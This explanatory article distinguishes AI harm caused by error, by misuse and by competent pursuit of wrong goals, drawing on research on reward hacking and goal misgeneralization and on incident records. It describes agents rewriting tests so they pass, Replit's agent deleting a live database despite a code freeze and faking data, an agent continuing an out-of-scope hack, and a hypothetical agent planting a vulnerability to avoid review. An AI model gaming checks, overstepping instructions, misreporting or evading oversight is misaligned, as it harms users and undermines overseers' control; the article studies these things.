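# Competent pursuit of wrong goals versus capability failures as sources of AI harm

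## Three ways an AI system can do harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm because it lacks the skill or information its task requires, because someone deliberately uses it to hurt others, or because it skillfully brings about an outcome nobody wanted. AI safety researchers distinguish these cases mainly because they need different remedies. Greater capability reduces errors, but it does not deter malicious users, and it may make a system with the wrong goal better at achieving that goal.

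A small software example covers all of these cases. A programmer maintains a billing program. Several of its tests, short pieces of code that compare the program's output with the right answer, have started to fail. The programmer tells a coding agent to make the tests pass. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little supervision.

In one version of the story, the agent repairs the tax calculation but accidentally breaks refund handling. No test covers refunds, and the company overcharges its customers. This is a capability failure, harm that occurs because the system could not do what the programmer wanted or did not know that its action was harmful. In another version, a thief asks the agent for malware that copies customers' card numbers to an outside server. This is misuse, harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system.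 In the last version, the agent is able to repair the program but instead rewrites the tests to accept the wrong totals. Every test passes, but the bills are still wrong. This is competent pursuit of a wrong goal, in which a system that could do what the programmer wanted skillfully achieves something else.

A capability is something a system can do when asked in the right way, even if it doesn't do it every time. A goal is an outcome that the system's behavior tends toward in varied circumstances, even when an obstacle forces it to change its methods. If the agent finds the test files locked and instead makes the billing program recognize the tests and print the expected answers, it is behaving like a system whose goal is passing tests.

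Intent, meaning what a person wanted to happen, is harder to pin down. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader aim, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. The agent that rewrote the tests followed its explicit instruction but missed the broader aim of producing correct bills. Großmann worries that unless someone specifies the relevant intention beforehand, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, it would have done nothing wrong by the knowledge of the time, and later harm from Transformers would not change that. In the billing case, the intention is easy to specify beforehand because nearly any programmer would say that the tests are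 there to check the program, but many real instructions are vaguer.

Alignment is the field's usual word for a match between a system and human intent, but people use it too loosely to separate errors from wrong goals. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common usage, in which an aligned system reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. The broken refunds and the doctored tests are the same kind of failure on that usage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, adopt a narrower usage as a first approximation, calling a system aligned if it *tries* to do what its designers or users want. Such a system can still get things wrong, but by mistake rather than out of malice, as *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) puts it. The same paper concedes that nobody knows how to express "trying" mathematically, and that asking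 the system doesn't solve the problem while nobody knows whether to trust its answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also stress an awkward fact about misuse, which is that a thief needs an agent that is aligned in this narrower sense, since it has to do as it is told.

### Training by reward

To build a coding agent, developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, including code. Much of the later training uses reward, a score for strengthening some behaviors and weakening others. The model attempts a task many times. A scorer (which may be a program, a test suite or another model) decides whether each attempt counts as a success, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. To make the model an agent, developers connect it to software that runs the commands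 it writes and returns the results, so that it can read an error message and try something else.

Test suites are a convenient way to score programming tasks, but if the score depends only on whether the tests pass, a model earns as much for altering the tests as for fixing the program. A model that can't find the bug gets full marks for altering the tests and none for honestly reporting that it failed. This is an example of reward misspecification, in which a training score ranks some unwanted behavior above the wanted behavior. When a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, researchers call this reward hacking.

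None of this implies that the model's goal is reward. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that reward changes the model's parameters without thereby becoming its goal. A model with a long record of high scores may have acquired a tendency to repair programs, to satisfy tests, or to please whoever does the grading, and these tendencies can produce the same behavior on the training tasks. They may produce different behavior under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained a system and those it meets later. For example, the test files may have been locked in training but editable on the programmer's machine. Sometimes the model's skills fail under such a shift, and the result is ordinary error. In goal misgeneralization, the skills still work in the new situation but serve a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

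### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, sorts these harms into four risk areas. The paper focuses on severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. However, the four areas apply to AI in general and fit the billing program well enough.

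| Risk area | What happens | Main driver | In the billing example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A thief asks for code that copies card numbers |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | The agent doctors the tests |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realizing it | The real world is complex | The agent breaks refunds, which no test covers |
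| Structural risks | People, organizations or AI systems interact in a harmful way, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | Rival firms all cut human review of agents' code to keep pace |

Shah and colleagues chose these areas to group harms that respond to similar countermeasures, and they say that the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The researchers' definition of misuse also requires that the harm go against the developer's intent, so it excludes a company that builds a system to attack someone. The plainer sense of misuse, harm that a person causes on purpose, includes that case.

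### What "knowingly" covers

Whether a harm counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on what the AI system knew. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The line burns out and the power fails. This is a mistake, but the same outage would be a case of misalignment if the agent had known that the line needed maintenance and that its operators would object.

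Whether a system knew its output was harmful matters, even when the harm is the same, because it affects which safeguards can work. If the cause of the harm lies inside the system, an overseer with access to everything the system "knew" could in principle catch it. Shah and colleagues base their approach to misalignment on this idea, which they call informed oversight. If the cause lies outside the system, inspecting the system would not reveal it. They give the example of a system that designs a new chemical compound with destructive properties it had no way to foresee. Overseers who shared all of its knowledge would have approved the design too. To guard against mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend making systems more capable, not deploying them where the stakes are extreme, automatically checking each action before it takes effect, and releasing systems in stages.

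Shah and colleagues read "knowingly" so broadly that a system can knowingly do harm without anything like awareness. It meets their criterion if it produced the harmful output for an *intrinsic reason*, a factor that the system could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. They compare such factors to a person's unconscious biases. An *extrinsic reason* lies in surroundings that the system had no information about, as when an assistant jokes about death with no way of knowing that the user is at a funeral.

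The misalignment area therefore includes many cases that involve no plotting or concealment. One is a model that rejects loan applications from minority groups too often, if some part of it responds to the applicant's group. Others are an assistant that praises an argument because the user likes it and a trading system that training has led to "honestly believe" its frauds are legitimate.

Because this definition is so broad, classifying a harm can depend on facts about the inside of the model that are often unavailable. Shah and colleagues count it as a mistake when a system takes a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggests glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Yet if a probe found that the model had internally represented the remark as sarcastic, the same suggestion would arguably count as misalignment under their definition. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal is narrower than misalignment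 as they define it. The biased loan model meets their criterion, but it may show no sign of steering toward any outcome.

One of their own scenarios, about a coding agent, does fit the narrower notion. Developers reward the agent for the number of its proposed code changes that go into use, and it learns to get changes into use rather than to write good code. At first it writes efficient code with mediocre, easily passed tests, and takes shortcuts where the human reviewers are unlikely to look. Later the developers, pleased with the results, give it more permissions and less oversight. It then slips in a vulnerability that lets it put code into use without review. The scenario is hypothetical, and Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had not yet observed goal misgeneralization producing goals with such a long horizon.

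### Goals as a way of predicting behavior

Saying that an agent has learned a goal need not be a claim about an inner life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways for an opponent to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the opponent uses the laws of physics to trace the state of the computer's circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, the opponent follows the program's instructions, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for that, even for their designers. That leaves the *intentional stance*, from which the opponent credits the computer with certain information and goals, then works out the most reasonable move. The predictions are the same whether the opponent calls these things beliefs and desires or, in Dennett's phrase, "Intentional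 whatnots", and they require no assumption about consciousness.

The method could seem too easy, because it applies even to a lectern. *True Believers*, a later essay by Dennett (1981), considers a lectern that one might describe as a rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because everyone knew that already. Ascribing a goal to a coding agent has to lead to predictions that a list of the agent's past actions would not. "It aims to get the tests to pass" is a useful description if it leads us to predict, for instance, that the agent will look for another route when the test files are locked, or ignore a serious fault that no test covers.

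Philosophers disagree about what else a successful prediction shows, though the answer makes no difference to the customers with the wrong bills. Dennett also claimed that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of the stance as good evidence that AI systems really are agents, whereas *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) insists that this conclusion needs independent support. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes a passage that defines a quasi-belief exactly as some philosophers define belief, but without the claim that it is real belief.

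A more practical difficulty is that the stance works best when the observer already knows part of the answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that any two of beliefs, desires and actions help an observer infer the third. Hunger and fear are safe guesses about what drives an animal, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, and its apparent beliefs shift with the wording of the prompt. What looks like strategy may also be reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be planning to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues thought reflex was the more likely explanation for models that learn to modify tests in training.

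Some later evidence is harder to explain as reflex. Großmann cites a 2026 investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its work, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its action, so this does not prove that the agent had a goal. The case is also not purely one of pursuing a wrong goal, because the agent apparently could not do the task, although it could have stopped and reported that.

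Skilled pursuit of a wrong goal may therefore not be a new category of harm, since employees have always gamed their targets and computers have always followed instructions literally. Even if the category is new, it is unclear whether coding agents that tamper with their tests already belong in it or have only learned bad behavior from a badly designed score.

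## How errors and misuse cause the harms recorded so far

A badly designed score also helps to explain hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that are the best-known AI error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

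Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It can learn patterns such as spelling from examples, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model that has never seen someone's birthday cannot tell which date is right, but it produces a specific date anyway because the text it imitates is full of them.

Kalai and colleagues' proof compares generating true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can be used to sort the mixture by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The proof shows that the model's rate of false statements when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. This holds if there are many more ways to be wrong than right and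 if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Under these conditions, the model must generate some false statements when nobody could sort the true ones from the false, as with birthdays that don't appear in the training text.

For facts without a pattern, they derive a simpler estimate. The error rate should be at least about the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because that share indicates how many others the text never mentions. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

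Other falsehoods come from a weak model or bad source material. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models also repeat misconceptions common in their training text.

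Hallucination can still be avoided. A program that had a fixed list of questions and answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Developers could use the second stage of training to teach a model similar restraint, but the usual tests discourage it.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% confident in its best guess therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% confident.

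Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question, deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and giving 0 points for "I don't know". A guess made with confidence *p* then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The table gives the average score for guessing under three penalties.

| Confidence in the guess | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty of 9 (*t* = 90%) |
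| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −7.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which scores a software repair by whether it passes a set of tests, much like the scorer in the billing example. The argument is about the tests developers use to compare models, so it applies to training only to the extent that developers tune their models to do well on them. They probably do so to a large extent, given how much attention leaderboards get.

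Some hallucinations are behavior that the scoring rewarded, which makes the usual practice of classifying hallucinations as errors awkward. Whether a particular falsehood is a capability failure depends on what the model could have done instead. If it had no sign that its answer was doubtful, or had learned a common myth as fact, the failure is one of capability. If it could have recognized its uncertainty and said so, but guessed because guesses score well, the failure resembles competent pursuit of a wrong goal, though a habit of guessing is a goal only in a weak sense. This second case is a real possibility, since Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found signals of uncertainty inside models.

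Recent measurements suggest that much guessing is avoidable in this way. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026 it found that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Extra knowledge cannot explain so large a drop, so most of it must come from the newer model declining to answer more often.

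Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, uses harder questions, so its results can't be compared with September's. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) was only 46, which implies 22 wrong answers per hundred questions and a rate of about 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 implies about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it ranks above Fable when each wrong answer subtracts a point, despite its lower accuracy.

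### Agents that deleted data and mail

A false statement does harm when somebody relies on it, but an agent can do harm directly. In two well-publicized cases, agents destroyed things after their users had told them not to change anything.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. According to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent also fabricated data to cover up the error. It told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

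A misunderstanding probably did not cause the deletion. In a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin complained that he could not get the agent to stop ignoring his freezes "for more than a chat or two", which suggests that it could follow them briefly. From the public accounts, the agent appears to have overridden an explicit order, although the order may no longer have been in the text the model was working from. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model's account of itself is weak evidence.

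The freeze was also only a request, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from changing the live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded with two fixes that don't require knowing why the agent acted as it did: automatically separating live databases from those used in development, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The cause is clearer in the second case. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the rest of her instruction as "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces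 the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary to make room. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

The agent had lost the instruction that made its action wrong, so on this explanation the deletion was a capability failure. Two details fit this explanation less well. Yue also sent new commands to stop after the deletions had begun, and it is unclear why those failed. She had also tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's settings, and later wondered whether she had missed one. If she had, the agent was following that instruction instead of the one she cared about.

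Accounts differ even on the amount of damage. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. The OECD's entry on Replit mentions "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

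The faked data made Replit's agent look sinister, but concealment may be uncommon when agents damage databases. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examined 739 experimental trials in which an agent had done damage. In 123 of them the agent wrote no final report, nearly always because it had run out of steps. An automatic check flagged 49 of the 616 written reports for missing or denying the damage, but the researchers read those 49 and found that 23 were accurate. That leaves 26 inaccurate reports, about 4% of those written. The true figure could be higher, since nobody reread the reports that had passed the check.

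Irreversible damage is unusual in everyday use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions for moments when the developer pushed back. About 90% of these episodes created extra work for developers and reduced their trust in the agent, rather than causing irreversible damage.

### A case of misuse

In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, used voice-cloning software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). Prosecutors allege that a husband and wife ran the operation like a sales company, with one team creating dating-app profiles to find victims and others handling "new customers" and "returning customers". If the allegations are true, the software did what its users wanted, and a better voice model would have made the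 scam more effective.

Other cases combine misuse and error. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to transfer US$200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. The person meant to take the money, and the bot failed to recognize the trick. A collection that allows only one label per incident can record either the misuse or the error, but not both.

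### How incident collections divide the harms

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the media, about harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Its website breaks down 988 incidents by the risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, using labels assigned by an automatic classifier.

| Category | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
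| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Others | 40 | 4% |

The classifier put 253 of the 261 system failures under "lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most eight for the other subcategories, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which covers reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. If these labels are accurate, competent pursuit of a wrong goal accounts for less than 1% of these incidents.

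Misuse has a larger share in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the same categories to a larger set of incidents from the same database. Malicious actors account for 35% of incidents and system failures for 22%. Among risks reported in 2025, malicious actors accounted for 57%, and most incidents in that category are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The initiative found that from 2021 to 2025 the share of fraud rose and the share of incidents due to lack of capability fell. The tracker now covers about 1,600 incidents, roughly half of them caused intentionally.

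More recent additions to the database look similar. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by the database's editor, groups the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 by theme. The largest groups are scams and impersonation (27 incidents), political influence operations (25), errors in legal and other formal records (19), and robots and other physical systems (18). Only 11 are in the group for agents and cybersecurity. Many of the 19 errors in formal records are invented citations in court filings. These are hallucinations, so it is again unclear whether the cause was ignorance or guessing that had been rewarded.

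Reports from users of AI agents give a very different impression. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, collected from software bug trackers and the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. Each report can carry several labels. The most common is "overeagerness" (43% of reports). Others include destructive actions (17%), sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear (9%), reward hacking (6%) and test tampering (about 1%). Most reports (79%) describe negligible or minor harm, and 3% describe severe harm.

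Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model assigned the labels. None of the published categories covers ordinary error, so an agent that deleted a folder because it misread a file path could still be listed under "destructive actions", in a collection whose title is about AIs not doing what their users want. LessWrong is also a forum where many people worry about AI risk. The corpus is good evidence that users often run into agents that exceed their instructions, but it cannot be used to determine how many of those agents were pursuing a goal of their own.

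### Are present harms "mostly" error and misuse?

Misuse and lack of capability together make up 536 of the database's 988 incidents, or 54%, so the claim only just holds. Most of the rest are in categories that describe the harm rather than its cause. A hiring tool that ranks women too low belongs under discrimination whether its data were poor, its owner wanted that result, or it had learned to pursue the wrong target. Many of these incidents are probably errors or misuse too, but the categories don't show this.

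The counts also depend heavily on who reports incidents and what people search for. Scam victims complain and prosecutors announce charges, while fake videos of politicians are made for the public to see. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns of sampling bias because submission is voluntary. One large cluster of incidents came from Atherton's own search through news from Kosovo, and he cautions against using the groups to measure how often harms occur. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly describes systematic data on the prevalence of AI-enabled scams and blackmail as limited.

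Counting incidents is a crude way to measure harm, because incidents vary so much in scale. A scam network that used 15,500 web domains counts as one incident, and so does an AI name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. Harm that doesn't come from a single event, such as the effect of a recommendation system that favors whatever keeps people watching, is hard to record.

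Agents, the systems most likely to pursue a wrong goal skillfully, are also a minority in these collections. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found 695 incidents involving an agent among the 3,754 records, some of them duplicates, in two public repositories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records, which it sorts mainly by whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced output that a person acted on. The agent acted in 380 of them, but this classification does not show whether it acted out of ignorance.

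A wrong goal can easily be recorded as a malfunction. If the agent in the billing example had doctored its tests, customers would have noticed wrong bills, and a newspaper would have reported a billing error. Only someone who read the agent's changes to the tests would have had reason to describe it differently. The OECD's entry on Yue's email describes an agent that "malfunctioned by ignoring a critical safety rule", which could equally mean that the agent lost the instruction or that it deliberately flouted it. Bengio and colleagues put both unreliable systems and loss of control under the heading "malfunctions". That is a reasonable way to organize a report, but anyone who counts malfunctions this way will mix errors with loss of control, the most feared alternative.

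Better labeling would help, but it can't supply information missing from incident reports. In a pilot reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. After researchers refined its instructions, the best language model agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other. But the experts and models all worked from the reports alone. If a report leaves out what the agent had been told and what it did before the damage, the cause can't be determined from that report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) noted that a draft European code for AI developers called for "root cause analysis" of incidents, but that the EU had not yet described how to do it.

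Mislabeling is unlikely to change the basic ranking, though. If all 253 incidents under "lack of capability" were really wrong goals, misuse would still be the largest category. Many recorded failures are also hard to read as anything but error, such as the delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. The claim about misuse is therefore fairly safe for reported incidents, but the near absence of wrong goals is much less certain, because people who look for them do find them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both exceeding the task and some form of deception. METR selected incidents for that feature, so the list can't show their share of all harms, but 44 is already more than five times the maximum of eight that the database's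 classifications allow.

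## How a system learns the wrong goal from correct feedback

Incident reports seldom show what goal an agent was pursuing, but experiments can, because researchers choose what to reward in training and then observe the system in a changed situation. Some of the clearest experiments concern goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue an unintended goal even though it was scored correctly on every training task.

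The billing agent could have learned the wrong goal in this way if its developers had locked the test files during training and written tests that only a correct program could pass. The score would never have rewarded a bad repair, but an agent trying to fix the program would have scored the same as one trying only to make the tests pass. The two would have behaved differently only once they could edit the tests.

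### Two programs with the same score

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others at DeepMind, describes the problem in standard machine learning notation. A trained model is a function f_θ, where θ is the model's internal numbers. The function turns inputs into outputs. For example, it might take what an agent has seen so far and output the agent's next action. A scoring function s measures how well f_θ does on the training data, D_train, and training searches for values of θ that score well.

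Problems can arise when two sets of parameter values, θ₁ and θ₂, give programs that both score well on D_train but behave differently on D_test, the situations that come up after training. Which program training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that this type of model and training procedure tend to reach first.

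So far this describes any failure to generalize. A model that memorized its training examples would also score well at first and badly later. To single out wrong goals, the paper sets three conditions on the model's behavior in the new setting:

1. The model can do the intended task there, in the sense that a little prompting or extra training would bring the ability out.
2. Its actual behavior does not fit the intended task.
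3. Its actual behavior does fit some other task.

A model's behavior "fits" a task if the model performs that task well without being modified. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything, so it is about as undemanding as Dennett's intentional stance.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification. Unwanted behavior scores well when the reward is misspecified, whereas in goal misgeneralization it would score badly if anyone applied the training score to the new situation. The DeepMind researchers explain in a companion post that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that would give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. During training, OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put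 helpfulness first. InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters would have scored the robbery advice high and others low.

The DeepMind researchers suggest asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal over the model's advice. If so, the advice is a case of goal misgeneralization, and if not, the scoring was at fault. The researchers expect such questions to become harder to answer as training grows more complicated.

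### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only way to score is to reach the coin, which is worth 10 points. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

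In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still made its way skillfully to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a capability failure in the same game, which they illustrate by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

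The agent might have been trying to reach the end wall rather than to go right, so the researchers built levels in which it could walk through that wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The training method uses a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the critic had learned a different wrong target from the one the agent acted on. It gave its highest values to places beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which still uses this agent to explain goal misgeneralization, describes it as going to the coin's original location, but the test with the passable wall suggests that it was just moving to the right.

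Langosco and colleagues suggest that a wrong goal can be easier to learn than the right one because it may depend on simpler features or give the agent something to work toward more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care about food and love. They also point out that training must be varied enough to teach real skills. An agent that always saw the same level could memorize a sequence of moves, and would then fail if anything changed.

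The right kind of variety in training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent go after it far more reliably, and moving it more often helped further. Even the agent trained with the coin always in the same place missed it slightly less often than a player that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin had some influence on its behavior.

This fix looks easy because the researchers knew which feature to vary. Varying it too little may also fail. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, they trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

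*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes a more systematic approach, training agents to minimize their largest regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. Ordinary training raises the average score instead. If the coin moves in one level out of a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most a thousandth of the average, and training may never correct this. But missing the coin on that level produces the largest possible regret.

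The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that nearly maximizes the average score, but not training that minimizes the worst expected regret. In small grid worlds, methods that look for high-regret levels were more robust than randomly varying the levels, though they did not always find the ideal solution. Developers would still have to think of moving the coin and have a way to generate levels in which it moves.

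### Agents and devices

To say precisely when a failing system is still pursuing something, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its behavior. One treats the system as an agent with a goal. The other treats it as a device that follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives a probability to the system's trajectory τ, the sequence of situations it encountered and actions it took:

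p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules d

Here η(R) is how plausible the goal R was before anyone watched the system, and p(τ | R) is how likely a system with that goal is to take path τ. A common choice is to have p(τ | R) increase exponentially with the reward the path earns under R. By this definition, a system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent(τ) is on average larger than p_device(τ). The same calculation also gives the system's most likely goal, which is the R with the largest p(τ | R) × η(R).

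The researchers tried this in a small grid where each accessible square was a possible goal. In the table, a lower number means the explanation accounts for the path better.

| Behavior | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal in the familiar layout | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
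| Gets stuck when its starting point changes | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The calculation classifies only the capability failure as non-agentic. Successful behavior and the path to the old goal are both directed at a goal, so only the reward distinguishes them.

The method works in a grid because the researchers could list every possible goal. They acknowledge that in larger systems it is generally hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible, and that the computation soon becomes impossible. A team member later called their basic definition flawed in many ways, but knew of no alternative without similarly large flaws.

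*Goal Misgeneralization* adds a definition that avoids these calculations, based on what the model can do and which tasks its behavior fits. It also extends the idea from reinforcement learning (training by reward), which Langosco's team studied, to any system that learns. However, "fits some other task" is a weak requirement, because almost any regular behavior fits some task if one describes the task to match, much as Dennett's lectern can be said to succeed at staying put.

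### The misleading guide

One of the DeepMind examples shows why an agent that keeps its skills can do worse than an agent with none. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained points for the correct next sphere and lost points for a wrong one. In training it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner closely.

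When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and its score stayed near zero. They then restored the view and replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent crossed the terrain as well as it had before the flip, and it kept following the partner even though it could observe the points it was losing. It ended with a large negative score, worse than if it had wandered at random.

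A commenter on the researchers' post called such examples capability failures, arguing that the environment suddenly changes, the agent has no means of adapting, and "of course it fails". The objection has some merit. The agent could clearly navigate and follow, but it's less clear that it could have stopped following and worked out the right order from the rewards alone. If it couldn't, the first condition in the DeepMind definition is only partly met. Even so, incompetence alone doesn't explain a score that far below zero, which the agent got because it was good at following.

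According to the companion post, the researchers did not have to coax this agent into the behavior, though some of their other examples needed some coaxing. In the discussion, one of the researchers agreed that competent misbehavior was not the default in most situations for 2022 systems, but expected this to change as systems became more general.
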